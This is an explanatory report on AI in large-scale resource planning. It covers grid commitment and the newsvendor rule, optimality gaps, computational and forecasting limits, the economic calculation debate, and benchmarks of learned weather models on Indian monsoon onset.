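# How well current AI systems plan and manage resources at large scale

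## The problems, the AI systems and the measures of success

Electricity grids, farms, water networks and supply chains all depend on people deciding in advance how much of something to produce, store, move or buy. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of that work. Some systems forecast the weather or the demand for power, others schedule power plants or order stock, and a few run whole businesses, most of them simulated. How well they do this matters first to the people harmed by their mistakes. It also matters for AI safety, because it bears on how hard it would be to direct more capable systems. Directing them means getting them to pursue what their principals (the people they act for) want, telling whether they do, and correcting them if they do not.

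These problems are similar enough that much the same mathematics applies to all of them. *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019) counts over 15 research communities working on sequences of decisions under uncertainty, and puts them into one framework. Earlier decisions limit later ones. For example, a power plant that needs six hours to start cannot help at 6 pm unless someone switches it on by noon. The planner commits before knowing the demand, the rain or the wind. Some limits are absolute, such as the capacity of a water tank. Results come late and depend partly on luck. A farmer who sows in spring learns only at harvest how the choice turned out, and the weather also affects the result. The parties want different things, and the largest problems are hard in theory as well as in practice. *Day-ahead Market Clearing Software Performance Improvement* (Chen, Casto and colleagues,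 2015) describes the market run by MISO, a grid operator that then served 15 US states and Manitoba. The market had 1,401 generating units, 45,098 network nodes and 408 participants, each with its own commercial interest.

### Forecasting, choosing a plan and carrying it out

Managing a resource involves three tasks: forecasting what will happen, committing to a plan based on the forecast, and carrying out the plan while adjusting it as events depart from the forecast. California's grid operator, CAISO, has a separate market for each of the last two. It makes commitments in a day-ahead market and adjusts them in a real-time market. On May 1, 2026, it also began buying "imbalance reserves" (CAISO, 2026), which CAISO (2025) describes as cover for the difference between day-ahead forecasts and actual demand, sun and wind.

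A system can do well on one task and poorly on another. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, built 1,320 simulated stock-ordering problems and used them to test a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a standard ordering formula, separately and in combination. They scored profit as a share of an upper bound that no real planner could reach. When deliveries took a known time, the best arrangement was for the model to forecast demand and the formula to set the order. When a quarter of all orders never arrived and the rest came after a random delay, that arrangement scored 0.218, while letting the model place the order with the formula's figure as advice scored 0.385. The formula assumes a fixed delay and cannot detect lost shipments, and better demand forecasts do not correct either problem.

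### The kinds of system

A learned forecaster is a program fitted to past records. It outputs a number or a set of probabilities, and a person or another program must decide how to act on the forecast.

An optimisation solver does not learn, but searches for the best plan under a goal and constraints that people write down explicitly. Its standard use in electricity is unit commitment. *On MIP Formulations for the Unit Commitment* (Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson, 2018) defines this as setting the on/off status and output of power plants to meet forecast demand at least cost, within physical and operating limits.

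Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, by trial and error against a reward. *Towards Sustainable Hydrogen Systems* (2026) compares such policies with a controller that plans ahead in a hydrogen supply chain. The controller computes a new multi-step plan from the latest forecasts each time it acts. The learned policies are trained to maximize the same hourly profit, but they apply what they learned in training without computing a new plan. They account only implicitly for limits that tie one hour to another, such as the level of a storage tank, and a policy trained without forecasts tends to react to events instead of preparing for them.

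A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools. In the stock-ordering tests, the agent received the stock on hand, the demand history and its own earlier notes each period, and returned an order with reasons. It could use facts that no formula contained, such as that the product was swimwear. But Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, point out that the design of language models doesn't guarantee feasible plans or calibrated probabilities. They compared GPT-4o making the ordering decisions itself with a system in which language models only interviewed a simulated shop manager and explained the result, while conventional algorithms computed the policy. The second system cut costs by 32.1%. Giving GPT-4o the exact parameters did not help it, which suggests that it failed at the calculation. GPT-4o is an old model, so the gap is probably a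 different size for current ones. Baek and colleagues also found that a newer model did better with help from a formula. The model scored 0.494 alone and 0.538 when given the formula's recommendation, while the formula alone scored 0.445.

A company that reports using "AI" to run a warehouse or a grid may mean any of these systems or a combination of them. Legal definitions do not remove this ambiguity. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list search and optimisation methods among the techniques that count as AI, so a solver with no machine learning may qualify. They exclude machine learning that only speeds up an established optimisation method or a physics-based weather simulation. Evidence about one kind of system is weak evidence about another, so it matters which kind a report describes.

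### A worked example: committing power a day ahead

A utility can lose more money by forecasting demand too low than by forecasting it too high by the same amount. Suppose a utility must decide today how much power to commit for one hour tomorrow. Each megawatt-hour (MWh, one megawatt for one hour) costs $30 today. If the utility falls short tomorrow, it pays $150 for each missing MWh, and any surplus is wasted. It commits 100 megawatts (MW). If demand is 110 MW, the utility pays $1,500 for 10 MWh that would have cost $300 a day earlier, so the error costs $1,200. If demand is 90 MW, it wastes 10 MWh at $30 each, so the error costs $300, a quarter as much.

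To find the best commitment, take any amount q and ask whether one more MWh is worth buying. Write F(q) for the probability that demand is no higher than q. With that probability the extra MWh is waste and loses $30. With probability 1 − F(q) it replaces a $150 purchase and saves $120. Buying more therefore pays as long as

120 × (1 − F(q)) > 30 × F(q), which means as long as F(q) < 0.8.

The utility should buy in advance up to the 80th percentile of forecast demand, the level that demand stays at or below four times in five. In general, the right percentile is the shortage price minus the advance price, divided by the shortage price, which here is (150 − 30)/150 = 0.8.

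Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) states it in the same form. *Wind Energy* (2013) applies it to wind farms. A farm's best day-ahead offer is a percentile of its forecast output, and the costs of delivering too much or too little determine which percentile. *Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering* (2025) still starts from this rule. The rule assumes that the planner cares only about average cost and that every missing MWh costs the same, and neither assumption would hold in a blackout.

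Let demand be equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120 MW. The average cost of error per hour is then:

| Commitment | Average surplus | Average shortfall | Average cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 5.00 MWh | 5.00 MWh | $750.00 |
| 106 MW | 8.45 MWh | 2.45 MWh | $547.50 |
| 112 MW (80th percentile) | 12.80 MWh | 0.80 MWh | $480.00 |
| 118 MW | 18.05 MWh | 0.05 MWh | $547.50 |

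The best single guess of demand is 100 MW, but a utility that commits 100 MW pays $270 an hour more than if it committed the right amount, 112 MW. It can't work out the right amount from the best guess alone, because that also depends on how much demand could vary. If demand could only fall between 95 and 105 MW, the best guess would still be 100 MW, but the right commitment would be 103 MW. A planner therefore needs accurate probabilities for the possible levels of demand.

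California's grid operator faces the same choice at full scale when it sets its reserves. ESIG's *An Imbalance Reserve Product to Manage Uncertainty* (2024) explains that the original design used past forecast errors to estimate the 97.5th percentile of the upward gap between the day-ahead and real-time markets, and the 2.5th percentile for the downward gap. Under the newsvendor rule, the 97.5th percentile makes sense if a shortage costs 40 times as much as the reserve, and the 90th if it costs ten times as much. The operator's own market monitor, the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring, argued for the 90th or lower, and its comments of April 30, 2026 confirm that the operator chose the 90th for the launch.

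### Measures of success

A baseline is a simple method that a system must beat for its result to be meaningful. For the utility's forecast, it might be demand at the same hour last week. The European Commission's guidelines give similar examples, such as always predicting the historical average, and note that they help show whether a more advanced model adds value. Skill is the improvement over the baseline. If last week's figure misses by 10 MW on average and the AI forecast by 6 MW, the skill is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. The baseline must be fair, because a weak one exaggerates the improvement. A utility that always committed 80 MW would lose $2,400 an hour to error, and compared with that, even the careless 100 MW plan looks like a 69% saving.

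A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Over many hours, demand should stay at or below the stated 80th percentile in 80% of them. Suppose an overconfident forecaster gives a range of 90 to 110 MW when the true range is 80 to 120 MW. Its best guess is exactly right, but the 106 MW it gives as the 80th percentile is really the 65th. The utility therefore runs short in 35% of hours instead of the intended 20%, and pays an extra $67.50 an hour. Calibration is not enough by itself either, because a forecaster that gave the same wide range every day of the year could be perfectly calibrated yet unable to distinguish a holiday from a heatwave.

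A feasible plan breaks none of the constraints. If the utility's only two plants can deliver 60 and 50 MW, a schedule showing 112 MW is infeasible, whatever its cost. Learned planners have struggled with feasibility. *Operations Research Meets AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a competition to schedule a small test grid over 72 hours. A standard solver took about 100 seconds per case, and the target for learned models was about one second. Their main difficulty was producing schedules that obeyed the constraints, and repairing a faulty schedule could make it more expensive.

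The optimality gap is the difference between a plan's cost and the best cost possible. In the example, the cheapest plan costs $3,480 an hour on average, including the power itself, and the 106 MW plan costs $3,547.50, a gap of 1.9%. On a real grid nobody knows the best cost, so solvers compute a lower bound on it by solving an easier version of the problem, in which a plant can be partly on, say 0.4 of a plant. No real plan can cost less than the best solution to this easier version, so the gap is proven to be at most the difference between the plan's cost and the lower bound. MISO's target was a gap of at most 0.1% within 1,200 seconds. A plan that meets this target can still look odd. Chen and colleagues mention a small wind farm that offers its power free but stays switched off because using it would save less than the tolerance. In the competition, a simple step-by-step method that Tang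 wrote always gave feasible schedules but had a gap of about 10%, and some of the learned models beat it.

A gap of zero means only that the plan is the best one for the forecast and the prices that someone entered.

### Three kinds of failure

A competence failure occurs when a system pursues the intended goal badly. The overconfident forecaster that led the utility to commit 106 MW is one example. Liu and colleagues found another in older language models. They told GPT-4 that demand would fall evenly between 1 and 300 units and that each unit cost 3 and sold for 12. The best order was 225, but GPT-4 ordered 182 on average. When the cost rose to 9, the best order fell to 75, but GPT-4 still ordered 175. People in the original human experiment also ordered too close to average demand, though less so in the low-margin case. Gemini 3 Flash showed a related weakness in the stock-ordering tests.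 When the costs changed so that the target percentile rose from the 50th to the 95th, the share of periods in which the model, working alone, had stock left over rose only from 73.6% to 76.4%.

In a specification failure, the system does well on the stated goal or measure but does not achieve what its principals wanted. Suppose a cautious manager enters $600 as the shortage price when the true price is $150. The rule now gives the 95th percentile, and the software commits 118 MW, as instructed. California's reserve calculation may have been an example. It assumed a penalty of at least $247 for each MWh of uncovered shortage. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Comments on Day-Ahead Market Enhancements Configurable Parameters Working Group Presentation* (2026) called such a penalty unlikely, since the real-time market has other ways to fill the gap. If the monitor is right, even a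 flawless solver would buy too much reserve.

An oversight failure occurs when people cannot tell in time whether a system's output is good, or cannot correct it. The utility's best plan, a commitment of 112 MW, leaves a surplus four hours in five and costs more than a commitment of 100 MW in 56% of hours. A supervisor who judges it by a few days' results could easily overrule it and make things worse. The checking tools can also be wrong. Tang's simple scheduling method produced a valid schedule that the competition's reference software rejected because two signs in one constraint were inverted, an error copied from a typo in the later journal version of Knueven and colleagues' paper. The same software had generated the "optimal" schedules used to train the learned models.

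Human oversight can also improve results. In a classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues with 69 participants, people who saw the language model's recommendation and reasoning before placing each order scored 0.534, while the same system running alone scored 0.482. When people could only offer guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464.

The three kinds of failure can look identical in the accounts. The overconfident forecast and the mistyped price each cost the utility $67.50 an hour, but better training data would fix only the forecast. This distinction is essential to judging whether people can direct AI. A forecaster that misses a heatwave has shown a lack of ability, which is little evidence about whether people could control a more capable one. Wrong goals and failed checks are evidence about how well people can direct AI, and greater ability may not remove them. The amount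 of money lost or saved doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. To determine that, an investigator has to know what goal the system had, what information it received and what its supervisors could see at the time.

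## Theoretical limits on planning at scale

Even a planner with faultless software faces limits. There may be too many possible plans to compare, the future may be unpredictable beyond some point, and the facts a plan depends on may be known only to other people or may not exist yet. More intelligence helps most with the computation needed to compare plans, at least in practice. It can also improve forecasts, but only up to a limit, and scientists disagree about how far ahead that limit is. It can gather more of what people know than economists of the 1940s thought possible, but it can't gather decisions people haven't made yet.

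### Computation

The number of possible plans is a poor guide to how hard a planning problem is. If 100 power plants can each be on or off in each of 24 hours, there are 2,400 yes-or-no choices and 2^2400 possible schedules, a number with 723 digits. No computer could list them all. There are also about 10^29 ways to pick 50 plants out of 100, but anyone can find the cheapest 50 by sorting a price list. Scheduling the plants, a problem called unit commitment, is harder because the choices interact. Start-up costs, minimum running times and shared power lines make the right choice for one plant depend on the other plants and on the hours before and after.

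Computer scientists use two classes of problem to make this precise. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however long they take to find. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Unit commitment is NP-hard, so if P and NP differ, no algorithm solves every case of it exactly in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

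NP-hardness does not rule out useful planning, because it concerns finding the exact optimum in the worst case as inputs keep growing. A grid operator only needs a good plan for tomorrow's grid. Solvers typically find one with branch and bound. The solver keeps the best plan found so far, takes one choice, such as whether plant 7 runs at 6 pm, and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. For each case, it computes a lower bound on the cost by letting plants be partly on. If the bound for "off" exceeds the cost of the best plan so far, the solver discards all 2^2399 schedules with plant 7 off at that hour without examining them. MISO's target of a 0.1% gap applied to a market with over 33,000 on/off choices a day.

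Better algorithms make more planning problems solvable in practice, and AI can now design them. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave language models a description of a class of problems, such as stock control or managing queues, and asked for an algorithm. The strongest model, gpt-5.6-sol, matched or beat the best existing method on almost all test cases, even when it had to finalize the algorithm before seeing them. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* describes Dmitry Rybin's tests on a public library of difficult planning problems. In 2019, a commercial solver took 11 hours to find a solution to one packing problem, but nobody knew whether it was the best. GPT-6.2 Astra proved in 20 minutes that it was. It settled two other open problems in 11 and 34 minutes, but made no progress on a fourth in 150 minutes.

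Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make a problem easy, however. Suppose a grid operator wants to monitor as few substations as possible while covering at least one end of every line. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number. The evidence that no efficient method can guarantee a noticeably better result depended on the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), on the blog Computational Complexity, listed the conjecture among the strong assumptions that theorists could not be sure of. OpenAI's AI has since proved it, as *Open No More* (2026) reported on the same blog, so the hardness result now assumes only that P and NP differ.

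### The 2026 results on 3-SAT and linear programming

Another of those assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false. NP-hardness doesn't specify how slow the best algorithm must be, so many more precise results relied on ETH, a 1999 conjecture about 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to hold. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. According to ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c greater than zero.

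On October 26, 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation, and Anthropic then released its own. For n variables and m conditions, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for any constant c > 0, it falls below cn once n is large enough. Simpler proofs followed, including the one Cook described in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

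The theorist Lance Fortnow described the consequences of refuting the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). ETH implied that checking every group of k nodes was essentially the best way to find k nodes in a network that all link to one another. A stronger version of the hypothesis, which was also refuted, implied that some searches for a matching pair among n records could not go much faster than comparing every pair. Both statements may still be true, but the refutation removed the argument for them. The new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n stops. Translating a route problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears, and the best exact method still takes roughly 2^n steps.

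NP-hardness results still hold, because they never depended on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The case for believing that P and NP differ is also stronger than the case for many of the more fine-grained conjectures. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) points out that a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP. A similar conjecture about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points is equivalent to conjectures about only 15 to 20 other problems.

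The 3-SAT algorithm has not improved practical solvers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the settings in the algorithm's paper that it tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions an assignment must satisfy). No computer could store such an input. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will beat the method practical solvers use, which derives a new constraint from each dead end to avoid repeating it. He also asks what, apart from breaking codes, a proof that P equals NP would let anyone do that they can't already do by other means.

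The November result applies to the part of planning that has no on/off choices. Once a schedule fixes which plants run, deciding how much each should produce is, in simple models, a linear program, meaning that its cost and constraints are linear. The known polynomial-time methods for such problems took a number of arithmetic steps that grew with the number of digits in the data. OpenAI's AI found a "strongly polynomial" algorithm, whose step count depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, reports this result and another from the same day, which shows that the textbook simplex method cannot always run in polynomial time. The method moves from corner to corner of the region of feasible plans, and in some regions even the shortest path takes too many steps for polynomial time.

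Neither result gives a grid operator much reason to replace its software. Solvers already store numbers at a fixed precision, so removing the dependence on digits probably saves them little. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the smallest region the second proof constructs has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and that real simplex programs avoid the textbook walk, partly by shifting the constraints slightly. In a March talk, *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, Huiberts (2026) had described the method as much faster than theory could explain. MOSEK, which sells a commercial solver, built its new simplex code mainly from techniques published between 1988 and 2005. According to Google's solver documentation, one variant is so common inside programs for on/off problems because it restarts efficiently when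 only the bounds on variables change. Forcing a plant on or off changes only a bound.

### Several controllers who each see part of the system

All of this assumes one planner who sees the whole system. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) formalises the case where several agents each act only on local information, but their decisions affect all of them. For example, two operators might each run half of a water network. Every hour, each reads a gauge that shows "high" or "low", then opens or closes a valve. A complete plan for one operator must choose a valve setting for every possible sequence of readings up to that hour. Over 24 hours there are 2^25 − 2 such sequences, or about 33.6 million, so the number of possible plans is about 2 to the power of 33.6 million.

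A single controller can simplify such a problem by combining all the readings so far into one estimate of the network's state. Two operators who cannot communicate have no shared estimate, and each one's best action depends on what the other has seen and will do. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; journal version 2002) proved that even with a small number of agents, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not P equals NP. The worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2^n). The 3-SAT algorithm speeds this up slightly, but the time remains doubly exponential.

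More intelligence will not remove this worst case, but communication between the operators might. If they can share every reading instantly, without any penalty for communicating, their problem becomes that of a single planner.

### Predictability

A forecaster's initial measurements are never exact. In a simple chaotic system, the error grows by a constant factor, say doubling every day. Halving the initial error then gives one more day of useful forecasts, so good enough instruments could extend the forecast to any length.

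In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may not allow this. It contains swirls of every size, and small ones change faster than large ones. An error in a small swirl soon spoils the forecast of one twice as large, which spoils the next, and so on up to whole weather systems. In a standard version of the argument, each halving of size shortens the time this takes by a factor of 2^(−2/3), about 0.63. If the last step, to the largest swirls, takes five days (a figure chosen for illustration), then errors that start at infinitely small sizes need

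5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Instruments that resolve ten of these sizes allow predictions 13.4 days ahead. Resolving ten more sizes requires measurements about a thousand times finer and adds only about three hours. The argument therefore implies a limit on how far ahead prediction is possible, not just that predicting further takes more effort.

The length of the forecast horizon is less certain. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 study of an early weather model in which errors doubled every five days. They also note that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that affect the real limit. In later simulations, the limit was about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

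Vonich and Hakim tested how far ahead weather can be forecast using GraphCast, a model trained on past weather records. They chose 732 starting times in 2020, ran a forecast from each and compared it with the weather that followed. They then computed how to change each starting value to reduce the error, made the changes and repeated the process over longer and longer periods. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a subset of 61 cases run with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days and statistically detectable skill for 33.

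Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used the weather that came afterwards. The experiment shows that good starting states exist, but not that anyone can find them in advance. Adding the average adjustment to every start reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all of the gain came from adjustments specific to each day. The adjustments also partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults, since they reduced the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, another learned model. The difference between two nearly identical starting states in GraphCast doubles about every day, so each extra week of forecast would need a start about 128 times more accurate.

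GraphCast also lacks the very fast growth of tiny errors that Lorenz's argument requires. Vonich and Hakim suggest this may be because small swirls have little effect on large-scale weather. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace it instead to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They trained 12 networks of identical design on a simplified atmosphere. Networks trained only on the large, slow part forecast it well but showed no such error growth. Those trained on the full data showed the growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, where the version with 24-hour steps was skilful for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps.

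This makes GraphCast's missing error growth poor evidence about the atmosphere, though it doesn't account for the close match with a month of real weather. A theoretical limit can also fail because it assumes a particular method. An older estimate was that forecasting from past records alone would need about 10^30 years of data, if done by searching the records for a day that resembles today. Learned models now forecast from about 40 years of data. Lorenz's argument doesn't depend on the method in that way, so better AI could bring forecasts closer to the horizon without moving it. For decisions beyond the horizon, a planner needs reserves and reliable probabilities more than a better single forecast.

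### Information

Economists have long argued over whether a single planner could coordinate an entire economy. Ludwig von Mises began the economic calculation debate in 1920, arguing that without market prices for machines and materials, planners could not tell which use of them was cheapest. Oskar Lange, a socialist economist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short.

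Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) shifted the question from how to calculate a plan to how to use knowledge scattered among millions of people. Hayek granted that if one mind had all the facts, the rest would be a matter of logic. But much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which freighters would otherwise sail half empty. Hayek held that such knowledge cannot reach a planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality. Prices let people respond to changes without having this knowledge themselves. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know why.

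Lange replied in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, and that the market was in effect "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". He accepted that some economic processes would be too complex for any computer. Later work mostly supports Lange on calculation. Spyridon Samothrakis reported in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) that ordinary hardware could plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final ones. But Hayek had already conceded the point about calculation, so faster computers don't answer his objection about knowledge.

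Machine learning reopens the dispute because it captures knowledge that nobody has written down. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can turn local know-how into something a central office can store and use, which favours larger and more centralised organisations. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela take Hayek's side in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023). They argue that the knowledge behind prices arises only as people trade what they own, so no amount of data can replace trading.

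Electricity markets offer a partial test of central planning by computer. A grid operator such as MISO runs a central optimisation that sets both the generation schedule and the prices, much as Lange imagined. But much of the knowledge it uses still comes from plant owners, whose offers reflect what they know about their own fuel contracts and the state of their machines.

A planner could collect some kinds of that knowledge more directly than others. Meter readings, stock levels and river flows are already data. Hayek had in mind knowledge such as an engineer's sense that a certain turbine starts badly on cold mornings, but a model could learn this from sensors and start-up logs without the engineer putting it into words, so this part of his argument has become weaker. A plant's true running cost is harder to collect, because its owner may gain by overstating it. A more intelligent planner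 might infer the cost from past behaviour, though the owner could also get better at disguising it. The rules that reward or punish false reports therefore matter at least as much as intelligence.

Other facts don't exist until someone chooses. A household that has never had to pay extra to keep its heating on through a shortage may not have settled on how much it would pay, and it has nothing at stake when it answers a survey. A utility can find out by offering real tariffs and watching what people do, and AI could design and analyse these trials well. But a trial takes as long as the people in it take to decide, and its result may not hold once prices, incomes or appliances change. New products and investments are harder still, since there may be no past choices to learn from. Boettke and Candela have the stronger case on this point, although their argument requires people to make real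 choices with something at stake, and a planner to wait for the results, rather than private markets in particular.

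## AI forecasts tested against weather and demand records

Forecasting is the easiest part of resource management to test, because decades of weather and electricity records already contain the outcomes. Researchers can run a learned weather model on 60 past monsoon seasons and compare each forecast with what happened. But in several recent tests, using a different baseline or a different record of the same weather changed which forecaster scored best.

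### How a learned weather model works

A conventional weather model, such as the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), computes the weather from physical equations. A learned model gets its rules from past weather instead. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, describe the usual method. A neural network receives the state of the global atmosphere at one moment and outputs the state a short time later, often six hours. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the error

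‖x(t + 6 h) − N(x(t), b(t), θ)‖,

where x is the recorded state of the atmosphere, N is the network and b stands for any outside conditions, such as sea temperature. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each output back in as the next input. A ten-day forecast takes 40 such steps, and errors from the early steps carry over into the later ones.

The recorded state of the atmosphere is partly a model's output. Instruments don't cover the whole atmosphere, so most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction that ECMWF makes by combining past observations with an older version of its physical model. *RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared ERA5 with measurements from over 10,000 weather stations in 2025 and found a typical difference of 2.14 °C in air temperature.

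Some learned models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, give a single forecast. Others, such as Google's GenCast and WeatherNext 2, use random noise to produce an ensemble, a set of several dozen different forecasts. If rain falls in 20 of 50 forecasts, the model gives a 40% chance of rain. Google's NeuralGCM also produces ensembles, but it computes large-scale motion from physics and uses a neural network for smaller processes.

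### Hindcasts and overlapping years

A hindcast is a forecast of a past event made using only data available before it. Learned models need little compute to produce hindcasts, and the version tested is exactly the one that will run live, which is often not true of physical models. But a hindcast for 2020 is not a fair test of a network trained on that year's weather, because the training data included the outcomes. Few years of data remain for testing the newest models. ECMWF, for example, trained version 2 of the ensemble form of its learned model, AIFS, on data up to 2024.

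One way to avoid testing a model on its own training data is to train a separate copy for testing. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) tested Google's latest model on data from 2024, using a copy trained only on data through the end of 2023. The production version was trained on data up to June 30, 2026, so the scores come from a closely related model rather than the one in use. Li and colleagues instead tested eight published models on data from 2025 alone.

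Starting a test forecast from ERA5 can also give it information that a real-time forecast would not have. ERA5 combines observations over 12-hour windows, so its estimate for a given moment can include later measurements, and it becomes available only days afterwards. Masiwal and colleagues checked this for forecasts starting on May 20, 2025, and found no substantial qualitative difference between those started from ERA5 and those started from data available at the time.

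### The Indian monsoon benchmark

An Indian farmer who sows after an early burst of rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows. Masiwal and colleagues tested how well six learned models (AIFS, FuXi, FuXi-S2S, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM) and the physics-based model IFS predict when the lasting rains begin. They defined local onset as the start of the first five-day wet spell that was heavy enough by local standards and came after June 2, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala, in the far south. They took the true dates from rain gauges and used the average onset date in each grid cell, a square about 400 km wide, as the baseline. The forecasts started twice a week from early May, whether or not rain was near, so a model could raise false alarms as well as miss the onset.

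In the core monsoon zone in 2019–2024, most models' predicted onset dates were about two days more accurate than the historical average at lead times of 1–15 days. The models also missed fewer onsets, with about as many false alarms. At 16–30 days, most models matched the average or did worse, though IFS and GenCast kept some skill for about three weeks.

Six seasons provide limited evidence, because the zone's ten grid cells give only 60 local onsets and neighbouring cells share much of their weather. AIFS had also trained on four of the six years. The researchers therefore added 1965–1978, which predates the training data of every model they ran on those years. Over the combined years, most models at least matched the baseline, even at 16–30 days. This was mainly because the baseline was about a day less accurate than over the six seasons alone, perhaps because onset dates varied less after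 2019.

The ensembles generally overestimated the probability of onset, but GenCast and NeuralGCM still beat the historical average on all three probability measures at 15 days. No model was best across all regions and measures. GraphCast did worse than the baseline on dates and false alarms at the longer range in every period. FuXi predicted no onset in some seasons, and GenCast needed about 100 times as much computing as the other learned models.

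India's agriculture ministry used AIFS and NeuralGCM for forecasts it sent to about 38 million farmers in 2025. Neither model had trained on that year, and it was a hard one to predict, because the monsoon reached the south early and then stalled for over two weeks. Masiwal and colleagues report these scores for the core monsoon zone:

| Measure, 2025 season | Historical average | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
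|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 1–15 days ahead | 6.0 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| Missed onsets, 1–15 days | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| False alarms, 1–15 days | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Average error, 16–30 days ahead | 6.0 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| Missed onsets, 16–30 days | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |
| False alarms, 16–30 days | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |

AIFS and NeuralGCM were both far better than the average in the first two weeks. After that, AIFS was worse than the average on all three measures, while NeuralGCM was better on two.

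### Updating the baseline

A historical average is a weak baseline late in the season, because farmers can see whether the rains have started. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, built a baseline that includes this knowledge. In one area near 18°N, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the rains begin in the week after June 26. If they haven't begun by June 26, all the years with an earlier onset drop out of the calculation. The published figures imply that this leaves about 21.4% of years, so the chance becomes

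P(onset next week | no onset yet) = P(onset next week) / P(no onset yet) = 0.09 / 0.214 ≈ 0.42.

The difference strongly affects the scores. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. If 42% is the right probability, the static forecast of 9% scores 0.35 on average and the updated one 0.24. A forecaster who predicted no weather and only took into account that it had not rained would therefore show a skill of about 31% over the static forecast.

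NeuralGCM's raw probabilities did worse than the updated baseline. Correcting their overconfidence helped, but the baseline still did better on some measures beyond the first week. One reason is that the model's skill at predicting rain drops quickly with lead time. Another is that Aitken and colleagues used a stricter definition of onset, which requires that no ten-day dry spell follow within 30 days. Predicting onset 15 days ahead therefore requires a 45-day rainfall forecast, which current learned models can't usefully provide.

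The team used a regression to blend the AI forecasts with the historical statistics. For each of the next four weeks, it takes the updated historical probability and the wettest five-day and driest ten-day periods that AIFS and NeuralGCM each predict. From these, it calculates the probability that the rains will start in week one, two, three, four or later. Fitting the regression to outcomes from past seasons sets the weight of each input at each lead time and corrects the overconfidence. Some terms multiply inputs together, so a predicted wet spell counts for more on dates when a true onset is likely, and for less early in the season, when a dry spell often follows.

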